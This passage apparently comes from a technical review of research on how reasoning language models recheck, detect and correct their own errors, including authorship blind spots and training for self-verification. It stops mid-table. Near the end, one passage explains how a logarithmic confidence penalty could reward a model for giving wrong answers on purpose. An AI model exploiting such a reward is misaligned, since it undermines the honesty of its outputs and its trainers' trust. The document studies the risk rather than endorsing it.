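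An informal experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, tested the effect of errors more directly. The experimenter cut off the model's solutions to MATH problems about halfway and made a copy of each with the last number changed. In many pairs, the change made words such as "wait" and "actually" much more likely to come next. The experimenter then averaged the differences between the original and altered versions' hidden states at layer 20 to get a single direction. Holding the hidden state high along this direction made the model correct mistakes that weren't there, and holding it low made the model ignore real ones. The state was also high along this direction after at least one error that the model had made itself and never corrected.

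This is good evidence that a single signal can start a recheck, but weaker evidence that the signal represents an error. The experimenter kept only the 44% of pairs in which the changed number had a large effect on the next word, which excluded errors the model had overlooked. A changed number also tends to contradict the text before it, so the signal may respond to mismatched numbers, as the consistency heads in smaller models do. The experiment also did not measure how often the signal appears after correct steps.

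In ordinary traces, models often recheck most where they make the fewest mistakes. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that all four reasoning models it tested reflected on their reasoning most often on MATH500, a set of 500 problems that are easier than those in AIME. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted how many times a model states an answer in one trace. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 times on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the opposite pattern, averaging 2.5 on MATH500 and 3.1 on AIME 2025. These counts suggest that likely errors aren't the main trigger for rechecking, but they don't prove that rechecking is a habit, because easy answers may be easier to recheck.

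Uncertainty does not consistently trigger changes of strategy either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied when Qwen2.5-1.5B changed strategy partway through a reasoning trace. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. More uncertain traces were more likely to contain a change of strategy in cryptic crosswords, but less likely to in mathematics.

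What a "wait" does also depends on where it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds that it tends to jump at some point. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually double-checks or summarises a solution the model has already reached. Only the later kind gives the model a chance to catch an error in a finished answer.

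### How often rechecks change the answer

Kang and colleagues studied what happens after a reasoning model first states an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, which had 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH500. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that stated a possible answer. The text between one answer and the next counted as a recheck, with five possible outcomes:

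| Answer before | Answer after | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or changed a right answer to a wrong one. A model that replaces one wrong answer with another may still have detected an error, and counting only corrections would miss such cases.

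Long and colleagues examined how Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rechecked both intermediate results and final answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500. GPT-5 labelled each reflective step as a recheck of an earlier result or a rethink of the whole approach, then judged whether each recheck had found and corrected a mistake. About 85–95% of the rechecks were confirmatory. A person labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so 11% of the rechecks were corrective.

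Both teams conclude that rechecks seldom correct errors and that models could recheck less often. But Long and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to label a recheck "confirmatory" whether it confirms a right result, reaffirms a wrong one, or introduces a new error. The 85–95% figure therefore doesn't measure how many errors the rechecks missed.

The share of rechecks that are corrective also depends on which ones the researchers collect. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and again used GPT-5 to label them. About 30% were corrective, at least twice the share in their main analysis. They don't explain the difference, which could come from the problems, how they extracted the rechecks, or their decision to discard unclear cases.

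### What a perfect checker would score

The share of rechecks that confirm an answer barely distinguishes a perfect checker from a useless one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right at the first attempt, and rechecks each answer four times. A perfect checker would correct the ten wrong answers at the first recheck and confirm the answer in the other 390 rechecks, which is 97.5% of the total. A checker that approved everything would confirm 100%.

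More generally, let A be the share of first answers that are right and k the average number of rechecks per answer. If a checker fixes every wrong answer exactly once and spoils none, then

corrective share = (1 − A) / k

A low corrective share can mean that the checker is poor, that most first answers were right, or that the model rechecks each answer many times.

Two other figures are more informative: f, the share of wrong first answers that end up right, and s, the share of right first answers that end up wrong. Together they determine the change in accuracy:

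final accuracy − first accuracy = f(1 − A) − sA

Kang and colleagues report first and final accuracy but not f or s. Since s can't be negative, dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of wrong first answers gives a minimum for f. For Qwen3-8B, their figures imply the following:

| Problems | First answers right | Final answers right | Rechecks per trace | Corrective share for a perfect checker | Wrong answers fixed, at least |
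|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 5.9 | 1.3% | 67% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 4.8 | 1.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 5.1 | 5.4% | 28% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 3.3 | 5.6% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.7 | 11.8% | 9% |

On MATH500, even a perfect checker would have corrected an answer in only 1.3% of its rechecks, so a rate below 2% is not evidence of failure. Qwen3-8B seems to have fixed about two thirds of its wrong first answers on that benchmark. On AIME 2025, a perfect checker would have corrected an answer in nearly 12% of its rechecks, but Qwen3-8B's net gain was only 2.9 points. The same model may therefore recheck well on easy problems and poorly on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest of the eight models, shows a similar contrast. It fixed at least 67% of its wrong first answers on MATH500 and at least 3% on AIME 2025.

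The MATH500 figure could be too high. When people checked a sample of the answers that gpt-oss-120b had extracted, they rejected about 6%. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH500 were marked wrong, so even a few extraction errors could make up a large share of those wrong answers. If gpt-oss-120b extracted a partial result as the first answer and Qwen3-8B then finished the problem, this would look like a correction.

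The minimum can also understate the number of corrections, because changing right answers to wrong ones offsets them in the overall accuracy. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 53.3% for first answers to 52.1% for final ones. The model must have changed some right answers to wrong ones, but these percentages don't show how many wrong answers it corrected.

Smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning traces provide better evidence that rechecks are weak. After one of these models stated a wrong answer, its next answer was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. The models solved only about 26% to 45% of the problems, so they had many errors to fix. However, these rates are for a single recheck. At 5% each, five independent rechecks would fix about 23% of wrong answers.

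Removing rechecks is another way to measure their value. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's traces at the first answer, which cut the text by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Long and colleagues instead interrupted each recheck at its start with a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The models sometimes started another recheck anyway, so these drops may underestimate what rechecks contribute.

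Most of that contribution came from a minority of rechecks. Long and colleagues also tried interrupting a recheck only if at least 80% of the most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two of the models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, while the traces became about 8–9% shorter. The kind of calculation therefore helps somewhat in predicting whether a recheck is worth doing, although changes this small could partly be noise.

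### Fixed and spoiled answers after a forced recheck

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report both kinds of change, which makes it possible to calculate f and s directly. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each question, then asked it again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." They used 500 mathematics problems and 130 crossword clues, with many attempts at each from 20 stages of the model's training. Their counts imply these rates:

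| | Mathematics | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 32.2% | 9.7% |
| Wrong answers fixed (f) | 23% | 7% |
| Right answers spoiled (s) | 23% | 62% |
| Second answers right | 40.6% | 10.2% |

In mathematics, the model was as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If a model with 90% accuracy changed answers at the same rates, reconsidering every answer would lower its accuracy to about 72%. This may help explain why Sun and colleagues found such a large loss of accuracy when they inserted "Wait, let me double check" into solutions that were mostly right.

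d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro argue that the surplus of fixed answers in mathematics rules out random flipping. That seems right, but the surplus doesn't require error detection. If the model had ignored its first answer and tried again with the same chance of success on each problem, it would have fixed about as many answers as it spoiled. The crossword counts are close to this, with 5,380 fixed and 5,004 spoiled. In mathematics there were 50,574 and 23,500, so the second attempt was better than the first. It could have been better because the model found its mistakes, or because the added line made it reason more carefully from the start.

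Changes of strategy that the model makes without prompting look much worse. They occurred in 2.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces, and only 14% of those traces ended with a right answer, compared with 33% of the others. But a model is more likely to change strategy when its attempt is already going wrong, so the change may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. Even that comparison can't show whether an attempt would have gone better without the change, because one attempt at a problem may go wrong earlier than another.

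They also counted only clear changes of strategy, which GPT-4o identified from the text. A model can redo a sum and find a mistake without changing its strategy, so we can learn little about ordinary rechecks from these results.

### Rechecks that the model ignores

To measure how much each step of a trace affects the answer, Zhao and colleagues developed the True-Thinking Score for *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They slightly change the numbers in one step of a trace, ask for the answer immediately afterwards, and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

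- N = Pr(original answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − Pr(original answer | earlier steps intact, step changed)
- S = Pr(original answer | earlier steps changed, step intact) − Pr(original answer | earlier steps changed, step changed)
- score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the step is necessary, and S measures whether it is enough to support the answer without the earlier steps. Both tests are needed for rechecks because a recheck of a correct result is usually redundant. For example, a model might work out that 47 + 38 = 85 and then check it. If the first calculation is left intact, the probability of 85 might be 0.98 whether or not the recheck is changed, so N is 0. If the first calculation is changed, the probability might be 0.80 with the recheck intact and 0.10 with it changed, so S is 0.70 and the score is 0.35. The recheck didn't affect this answer, but it would have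 if the first calculation had been wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or lower. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that about 12% of the self-checking steps in a Qwen-2.5 model were decorative, and 21% in a Nemotron model. When they counted all kinds of steps, not only self-checks, about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest models they tested, were decorative on MATH. Across models, most decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

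Most self-checking steps therefore had some effect on the answer, but the threshold is very low. A step counts as having an effect if changing it moves the probability of the answer by little more than half a percentage point on average across the two tests. In the Qwen model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4% of all steps scored above 0.3.

In the clearest cases of idle rechecks, the model follows the altered earlier steps instead of a correct recheck. Zhao and colleagues tried to make models use these rechecks by steering with the average difference between the hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases, so the models could use the information in the recheck when steered.

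The steering increased the models' attention to a step whatever the step contained, and did not make them better at telling right steps from wrong ones. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to a step with changed numbers that the Qwen model had been safely ignoring, 55% of the model's answers on AMC problems that had been right became wrong. The setting is also artificial, because the model sees one recheck that contradicts many altered lines. Following the majority of lines is a mistake here, but it might often be sensible in an ordinary trace.

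### Rechecks that run and miss the error

To test whether models can recover from bad reasoning, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed text at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue from there. They used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and questions from mathematics, science and programming. The inserted text was one of four kinds:

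- empty rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an incorrect solution to the right question

When Yang and colleagues asked the models separately whether this text was helpful, the larger ones almost always recognised that reasoning about an unrelated question was not. Yet their accuracy still fell sharply when the same text appeared in their own traces. The worst result in any experiment was a model losing 92% of its original accuracy. A model can therefore recognise a problem when asked about it but fail to act on it while reasoning.

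All the models were poor at recognising incorrect solutions, even for questions they could usually answer themselves. But Yang and colleagues instructed them not to solve the question, and fixed the opening words of their reasoning to discourage it. Solving the question is the most obvious way to find out that a solution is wrong, so this test probably underestimates how well the models could recognise errors.

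The failures show how a recheck can miss the problem. Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model had failed to recover from a short passage about an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model re-examined its reasoning at least once, but it checked only the steps it was working on and never detected that they belonged to another question. Such a recheck could be accurate about every step it covers and still miss the error, as when a model asked for the area of a room correctly verifies its perimeter.

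In 16 of 30 successful traces, the model detected during its reasoning that it had the wrong question. In nine others it never detected this, but worked through the right question in the response after the trace. The remaining five were lucky guesses. More than a third of the right answers therefore came without a written recheck catching the problem.

Some of the failures happened because the models didn't start a suitable recheck. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after an inserted incorrect solution, or after an inserted complete solution to the altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. Even then, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved with no solution inserted. Telling the models in the original instructions to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

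### Corrections outside the trace

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted smaller errors, such as "3 + 4 = 6", into traces on GSM8K and MATH500 problems. They recorded separately whether the trace and the final response reached the right answer. In one example, the inserted error led to an answer of $20 in the trace, but the final response gave the correct answer, $18.

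For the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the most common outcome was a wrong conclusion in the trace followed by a right answer in the response. This happened in 55–78% of their attempts on GSM8K, while they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace much more often, in 43% of attempts on GSM8K and 82% on MATH500. Models can therefore catch inserted errors in their written reasoning, but some do so far more often than others.

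Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction and argue that the models detect the error internally. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again while writing its response, without checking the trace. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and by making the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". The recoveries continued in both tests. But even with the question hidden, the trace still contains "3 + 4 = 6", which gives the model the numbers to add. It could write 7 because 7 is the most probable continuation, so a right answer doesn't prove that it detected the mistake.

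Phan and colleagues also extracted a direction by comparing the hidden states of silent recoveries with those of responses that followed a correct trace. The words most closely associated with it include "wrongly", "nope" and "wait". On a set of mathematics problems, steering models along this direction made them about 5 percentage points better at finding the mistake in worked solutions they were given. In a few cases it also made them reject more correct solutions. The direction may make models more inclined to object as well as better at finding errors, although a score that combined results on correct and incorrect solutions still improved.

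Silent recovery was much less common when the errors were the model's own. Without inserted errors, at most 1.9% of attempts had a wrong conclusion in the trace and a right answer in the response. That figure has the same weakness as the share of corrective rechecks, because most traces had nothing to correct. Among traces that reached a wrong conclusion, the response was right in 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the problems, which is still far below the rates for inserted errors.

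The errors being compared differ in difficulty. All four models can add 3 and 4, so they are able to correct that slip. Their own wrong conclusions tend to come from steps they find hard, and a second attempt may well fail in the same way.

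## Whether models overlook their own errors more than others' errors

Inserted errors differ from a model's own errors both in who made them and in how hard they are to find. If a check responds only to the error, who wrote the answer should not matter. Several teams have tested this by changing the apparent author while keeping the answer the same.

A model might miss more of its own errors for two main reasons. It may use authorship as a cue, treating whatever appears in its own part of the conversation as settled. Or its own errors may be harder for it to catch because they are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. A model that associates Australia most strongly with Sydney may name Sydney as the capital and then approve the answer because of the same association, as it would if anyone else had given that answer.

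The two explanations could both be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the model uses authorship as a cue, its verdict should change when the same answer is moved from its own reply to the user's message. If the model checks an answer with the same knowledge that produced the error, it should accept its own errors more often than others' even when it can't tell whose they are.

### The same error in two places

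In a chat model's input, markers label each turn as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these markers to present the same error in two ways. In one, the user asks a question and the model's reply already contains a wrong answer, which the model may continue from. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message and the model starts a new reply.

The errors came from three sets of problems. The first has trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with the answer C. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into solutions to school-level word problems. The third has harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and counted how often they reached the right final answer:

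| Problems | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

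A blind spot of 0% means that the model recovers equally well from errors in its own reply and in the user's message, and 100% means that it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model in 2025, had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%, but even on the trivial questions it recovered from only 42.7% of errors in its own reply, compared with 99.7% of those in the user's message.

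The models clearly knew enough to answer most of these questions, so ignorance can't explain the gap. But the two versions differ in more than authorship. In Tsui's example, the model's reply already gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, and the model ends its turn. Replies usually end once they have stated an answer, so the model may stop without having judged it. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply, and it can get the right answer by solving the problem even if it doesn't detect the mistake. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position in the conversation, and limits the conclusion to "conversational role".

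The effect of "Wait" fits this reading. Adding the word after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although it gave the models no information about what was wrong. It may work mainly by making the model continue its reply, since "wait" tends to be followed by a reconsideration of what came before. All the answers in this test were wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes did when told to reconsider.

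Tsui also looked for the effect of conversational role in the hidden states of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering the models along the average difference between their hidden states for the two positions made them treat errors in their own replies more like errors in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the word problems rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, about halfway to the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect.

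The direction could represent authorship, but it could also represent whose turn it is to write. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, which suggests that the direction at least partly represents turn-taking. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so it seems to prompt corrections in a different way.

The gap was small or reversed in models trained to reason. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 91.6% of the word problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Such models are trained on many examples of text that corrects an earlier mistake, whereas most of the ordinary chat data Tsui examined had almost none.

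In a related finding, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that presenting a claim as someone else's helped models correct it more than telling them to distrust themselves or repeating the claim within their reasoning. Each setting had only 30 cases, and models that already found most errors improved little.

### Higher confidence in the same answer

Confidence ratings avoid the problem of replies that end too early, because the model must give one wherever the answer appears. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed each of the four options in turn either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was in that option.

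Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters were more confident in an answer when it was in their own reply. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with ratings from 0% to 100%, and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively.

Three of the four options were always wrong, so the model would not have chosen most of these answers. Plausibility therefore can't explain the difference, which is good evidence that models use authorship or position as a cue. Relying on this cue can lead to absurd ratings. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the options were in the model's reply and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

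The prompts for a percentage also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so part of the effect may come from the word "your".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, because this improved calibration. But lower confidence ratings alone could explain the improvement, especially since three quarters of the answers were wrong. In signal-detection terms, the results show a change in response bias, but not that a model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones when its answers are attributed to the user.

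### An earlier answer shown, hidden or replaced

An experimenter can delete a model's earlier answer from the conversation, which has no equivalent in people because they can't forget an answer on request. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to test how seeing its own answer affects a model. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt, which either showed that answer or replaced it with "xx", asked for a final choice. The prompt also gave advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or offered no opinion.

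Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. When advice disagreed with its first answer, it switched in 39.2% of trials with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma model also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

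A model has some reason to stay consistent with its first answer, because that answer carries information about what it knows. But Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence when it first answered, and seeing the answer again gave it no new evidence. When the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its final confidence was almost exactly what its initial confidence justified. When the answer was visible, its final confidence was 21 points too high on average.

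To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without reconsidering the question, the team asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. It still kept the false answer about a quarter of the time, but these figures average over different kinds of advice, which may explain some of the failures.

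In another version, which tested authorship more directly, the team told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). A visible answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. This is stronger evidence for an authorship cue than Tsui's results, because Gemma had to choose again in every condition.

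When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, advice that contradicted the answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while advice that supported the answer had roughly the right effect. Gemma's preference for its own answer was therefore not due to a general resistance to advice.

These experiments measure how readily a model changes its answer, not how well it detects errors. The figures for the latitude questions combine right and wrong first answers, so a model could change fewer answers without being worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

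### Wrong answers with the author hidden

The opposite approach is to remove the signs of authorship and see whether models still accept more of their own errors than of others' errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images such as scans and tissue samples. Six open models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

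The models might have been lenient towards all answers, so the team also had each of them judge wrong answers from all six. The prompt was the same each time and did not name the author. A direct comparison of acceptance rates could still mislead, because some judges accept almost anything and some models make unusually convincing mistakes. The team accounted for both with a statistical model. In simplified form, it is

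log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = leniency of the judge + persuasiveness of the author's errors + own-error effect

The last term applies only when the judge and the author are the same model. The team expressed it as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the error is the judge's own. It ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six judges.

Odds ratios can seem larger than the changes in percentage they describe. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the odds to about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, and an odds ratio of 8.53 would raise them to about 12.8 to 1, or 93%.

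A label or a position in the conversation can't explain this effect, because every answer appeared in the same way. The result weakens the authorship-cue explanation and supports the view that models find their own errors more plausible. The wording may still contain some cues, since Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recognised and favoured their own text. Such cues seem less likely to matter when an answer is only a word or two long.

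As in the comparison of Gemma's errors with GPT-4o's, a judge may reject more of another model's errors because it can answer more of those questions itself. Adjusting for a judge's general leniency and an author's general persuasiveness does not remove this problem. The odds ratio may therefore partly reflect gaps in the judge's knowledge of certain questions, rather than how convincing it finds a particular wrong answer. Both explanations concern the judge's knowledge of the subject, not whether it knows who wrote the answer.

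The models were also poor judges in general. Averaged over the five datasets, they accepted about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.4. The effect may be smaller for more capable models, or for models checking text they can work through step by step.

### Repeating the mistake

If a model trusts an answer because the model wrote it, hiding the answer and asking the question again should help. Jin and colleagues tried this with answers they knew were wrong. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave the same answer again or one compatible with it. The model could not see its earlier answer, so this is direct evidence that the same knowledge, or the same misreading of the image, keeps producing the error.

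The model accepted 83% to 95% of its wrong answers, depending on the dataset, when the second answer was used to check the first, compared with 68% to 76% when it was asked to judge the visible answer. Like the evaluation signal in Fleming and Daw's model, a second attempt helps only if its errors are partly independent of those in the first.

A narrower question worked better. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible difference that would settle which answer is right. It then looks for that difference without seeing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 40%, but also reduced the share of right answers it accepted from about 84% to 62%. The d′ rose only to about 0.6, so most of the change came from stricter judgements.

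Text models repeat their mistakes too. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026), models first answered questions directly and then solved the same questions with full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's direct answer was wrong, full reasoning led to the same wrong answer 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, 36% on DetectBench and 62% on MuSR, a set of questions about stories. A model with 80 billion parameters had similar rates of 32%, 35% and 59%.

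These percentages depend partly on the number of options, because two wrong answers are more likely to match when there are few to choose from. Some real reconsideration is also possible, since full reasoning replaced most of the wrong answers on two of the three sets, though not always with right ones.

Shen and Yao found a similar pattern when they sampled 20 separate answers to each question. When the most common answer was wrong, the other wrong answers tended to match it, and for many questions every wrong answer was the same. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the analysis includes only questions where the most common answer was wrong. But the wrong answers agreed more than they would have if the models had chosen evenly among the wrong options, and they agreed more in larger models.

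In another test, Qwen3-8B chose between two of its own answers, one from partway through its reasoning and one from the end. The answers were anonymous and their order varied. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 0% of cases on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro. When only the later answer was right, the model chose it more than 93% of the time. Shen and Yao attribute this to a preference for longer reasoning. The model may also have reached the same conclusion again and picked the answer that matched it, in which case the check would mostly measure the model's consistency.

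More capable models may make errors that are harder for them to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its mistakes, while two less accurate models, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, fixed 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. A strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so its remaining mistakes may be ones it lacks the knowledge to detect. The DeepSeek model's lower rate is also uncertain because the model made few mistakes.

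A model that tries again may repeat its errors, but other models can make different ones. Shen and Yao had three different models answer a question whenever Qwen3-4B's earlier and final answers disagreed, and average accuracy across seven question sets rose from 70.8% to 73.8%. Some of these models were much larger than Qwen3-4B, however, so the gain may have come from their greater knowledge as well as their different errors.

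### What moving a natural error achieves

Tsui's main results concern inserted errors, which a model can often recognise once they appear in the user's message. To test whether this also holds for natural errors, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

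Qwen2.5-7B solved 89.5% of the word problems when the user's message contained an inserted error, but only 6.4% of 172 problems when it contained one of the model's own mistakes. The second group included much harder problems. Leaving out the two hardest sets raised the figure to 12.5% of 64 problems.

Tsui treats these recovered errors as ones the models had the knowledge to catch, though a few recoveries may be lucky second attempts. The remaining cases are harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the knowledge to solve the problem, or the wrong solution in the prompt may have misled it. But if authorship were the main reason these models missed their natural errors, presenting the errors as someone else's should have helped much more. For small models on hard problems, the larger obstacle seems to be that a model checks an answer with the same knowledge it used to produce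 it.

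## Whether training can teach a model to detect its errors

A model that judges an answer with the same knowledge that produced it could still learn to use that knowledge better. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach this. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so what the model learns depends on the scoring criteria.

### What each training signal rewards

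Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, 5 pens are broken, and a model has to say how many work. It writes 12 × 8 = 86, subtracts 5 and answers 81. The right answer is 91. A model can learn to satisfy each of three training signals with or without real checking:

| Training signal | With checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | Redo 12 × 8, get 96 and change the answer to 91 | Get 12 × 8 right the first time |
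| Correct verdict on the solution | Redo 12 × 8 and reject 81 | Reject the solution because it is long |
| Confidence that matches success | Lower the rating after finding the mistake | Give a low rating to every problem with a two-digit multiplication |

Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, as *LaSeR* (2025) also notes, so rejecting long solutions can work well. If 80% of right solutions were short and 80% of wrong ones were long, a model that looked only at length would be correct 80% of the time.

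A model can correctly judge that a proof is flawed but cite a fault that does not exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to find faults in mathematical proofs, including its own. The training included "meta-verification", a check on the model's criticisms, so that it would report fewer nonexistent faults.

For confidence, Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), add a penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer:

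reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model has a chance p of being right, its highest average reward is p², which it gets by reporting q = p. The model therefore does best by answering as accurately as it can and reporting its true chance of success.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. With that penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. With the squared penalty, the honest report averages 0.25. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, also uses the squared penalty.

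None of this requires the model to find a mistake. In the earlier example, a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. If it reports those two rates, it scores an average of 0.53 per question. Perfect error detection would raise the average to 0.70, so training rewards checking, but the model may learn only to estimate how difficult each question is.

Training by imitation has a similar weakness. In *SVSR* (2026), Qian, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o write out reasoning, checking and correcting it until it reached the known correct answer, and trained a smaller model on these traces. They say this stage mainly taught the smaller model the structure of such reasoning, so they added a stage in which a stronger model compared the smaller model's traces and picked the better ones.

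### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded nothing except correct verdicts. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. Each step worked as follows:

1. The model answered each problem several times, and a program compared the answers with the known one.
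2. The researchers discarded malformed and very long outputs, along with problems the model never got right. They then selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
3. The model saw a problem with one of its own solutions and judged whether the solution was correct. It earned a reward if the verdict was correct.
4. Training made the judgements that scored above average more likely.

Because half the solutions were wrong, a model that accepted every solution would have earned only half the rewards. The model could still have used a problem's difficulty as a cue, since the researchers don't mention discarding problems that it always got right. If half of the right solutions came from such problems, a model that recognised those problems and guessed on the rest would give the correct verdict 62.5% of the time.

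After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions much more accurately. Training it to solve problems had not had this effect. Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training on answers | After training on verdicts |
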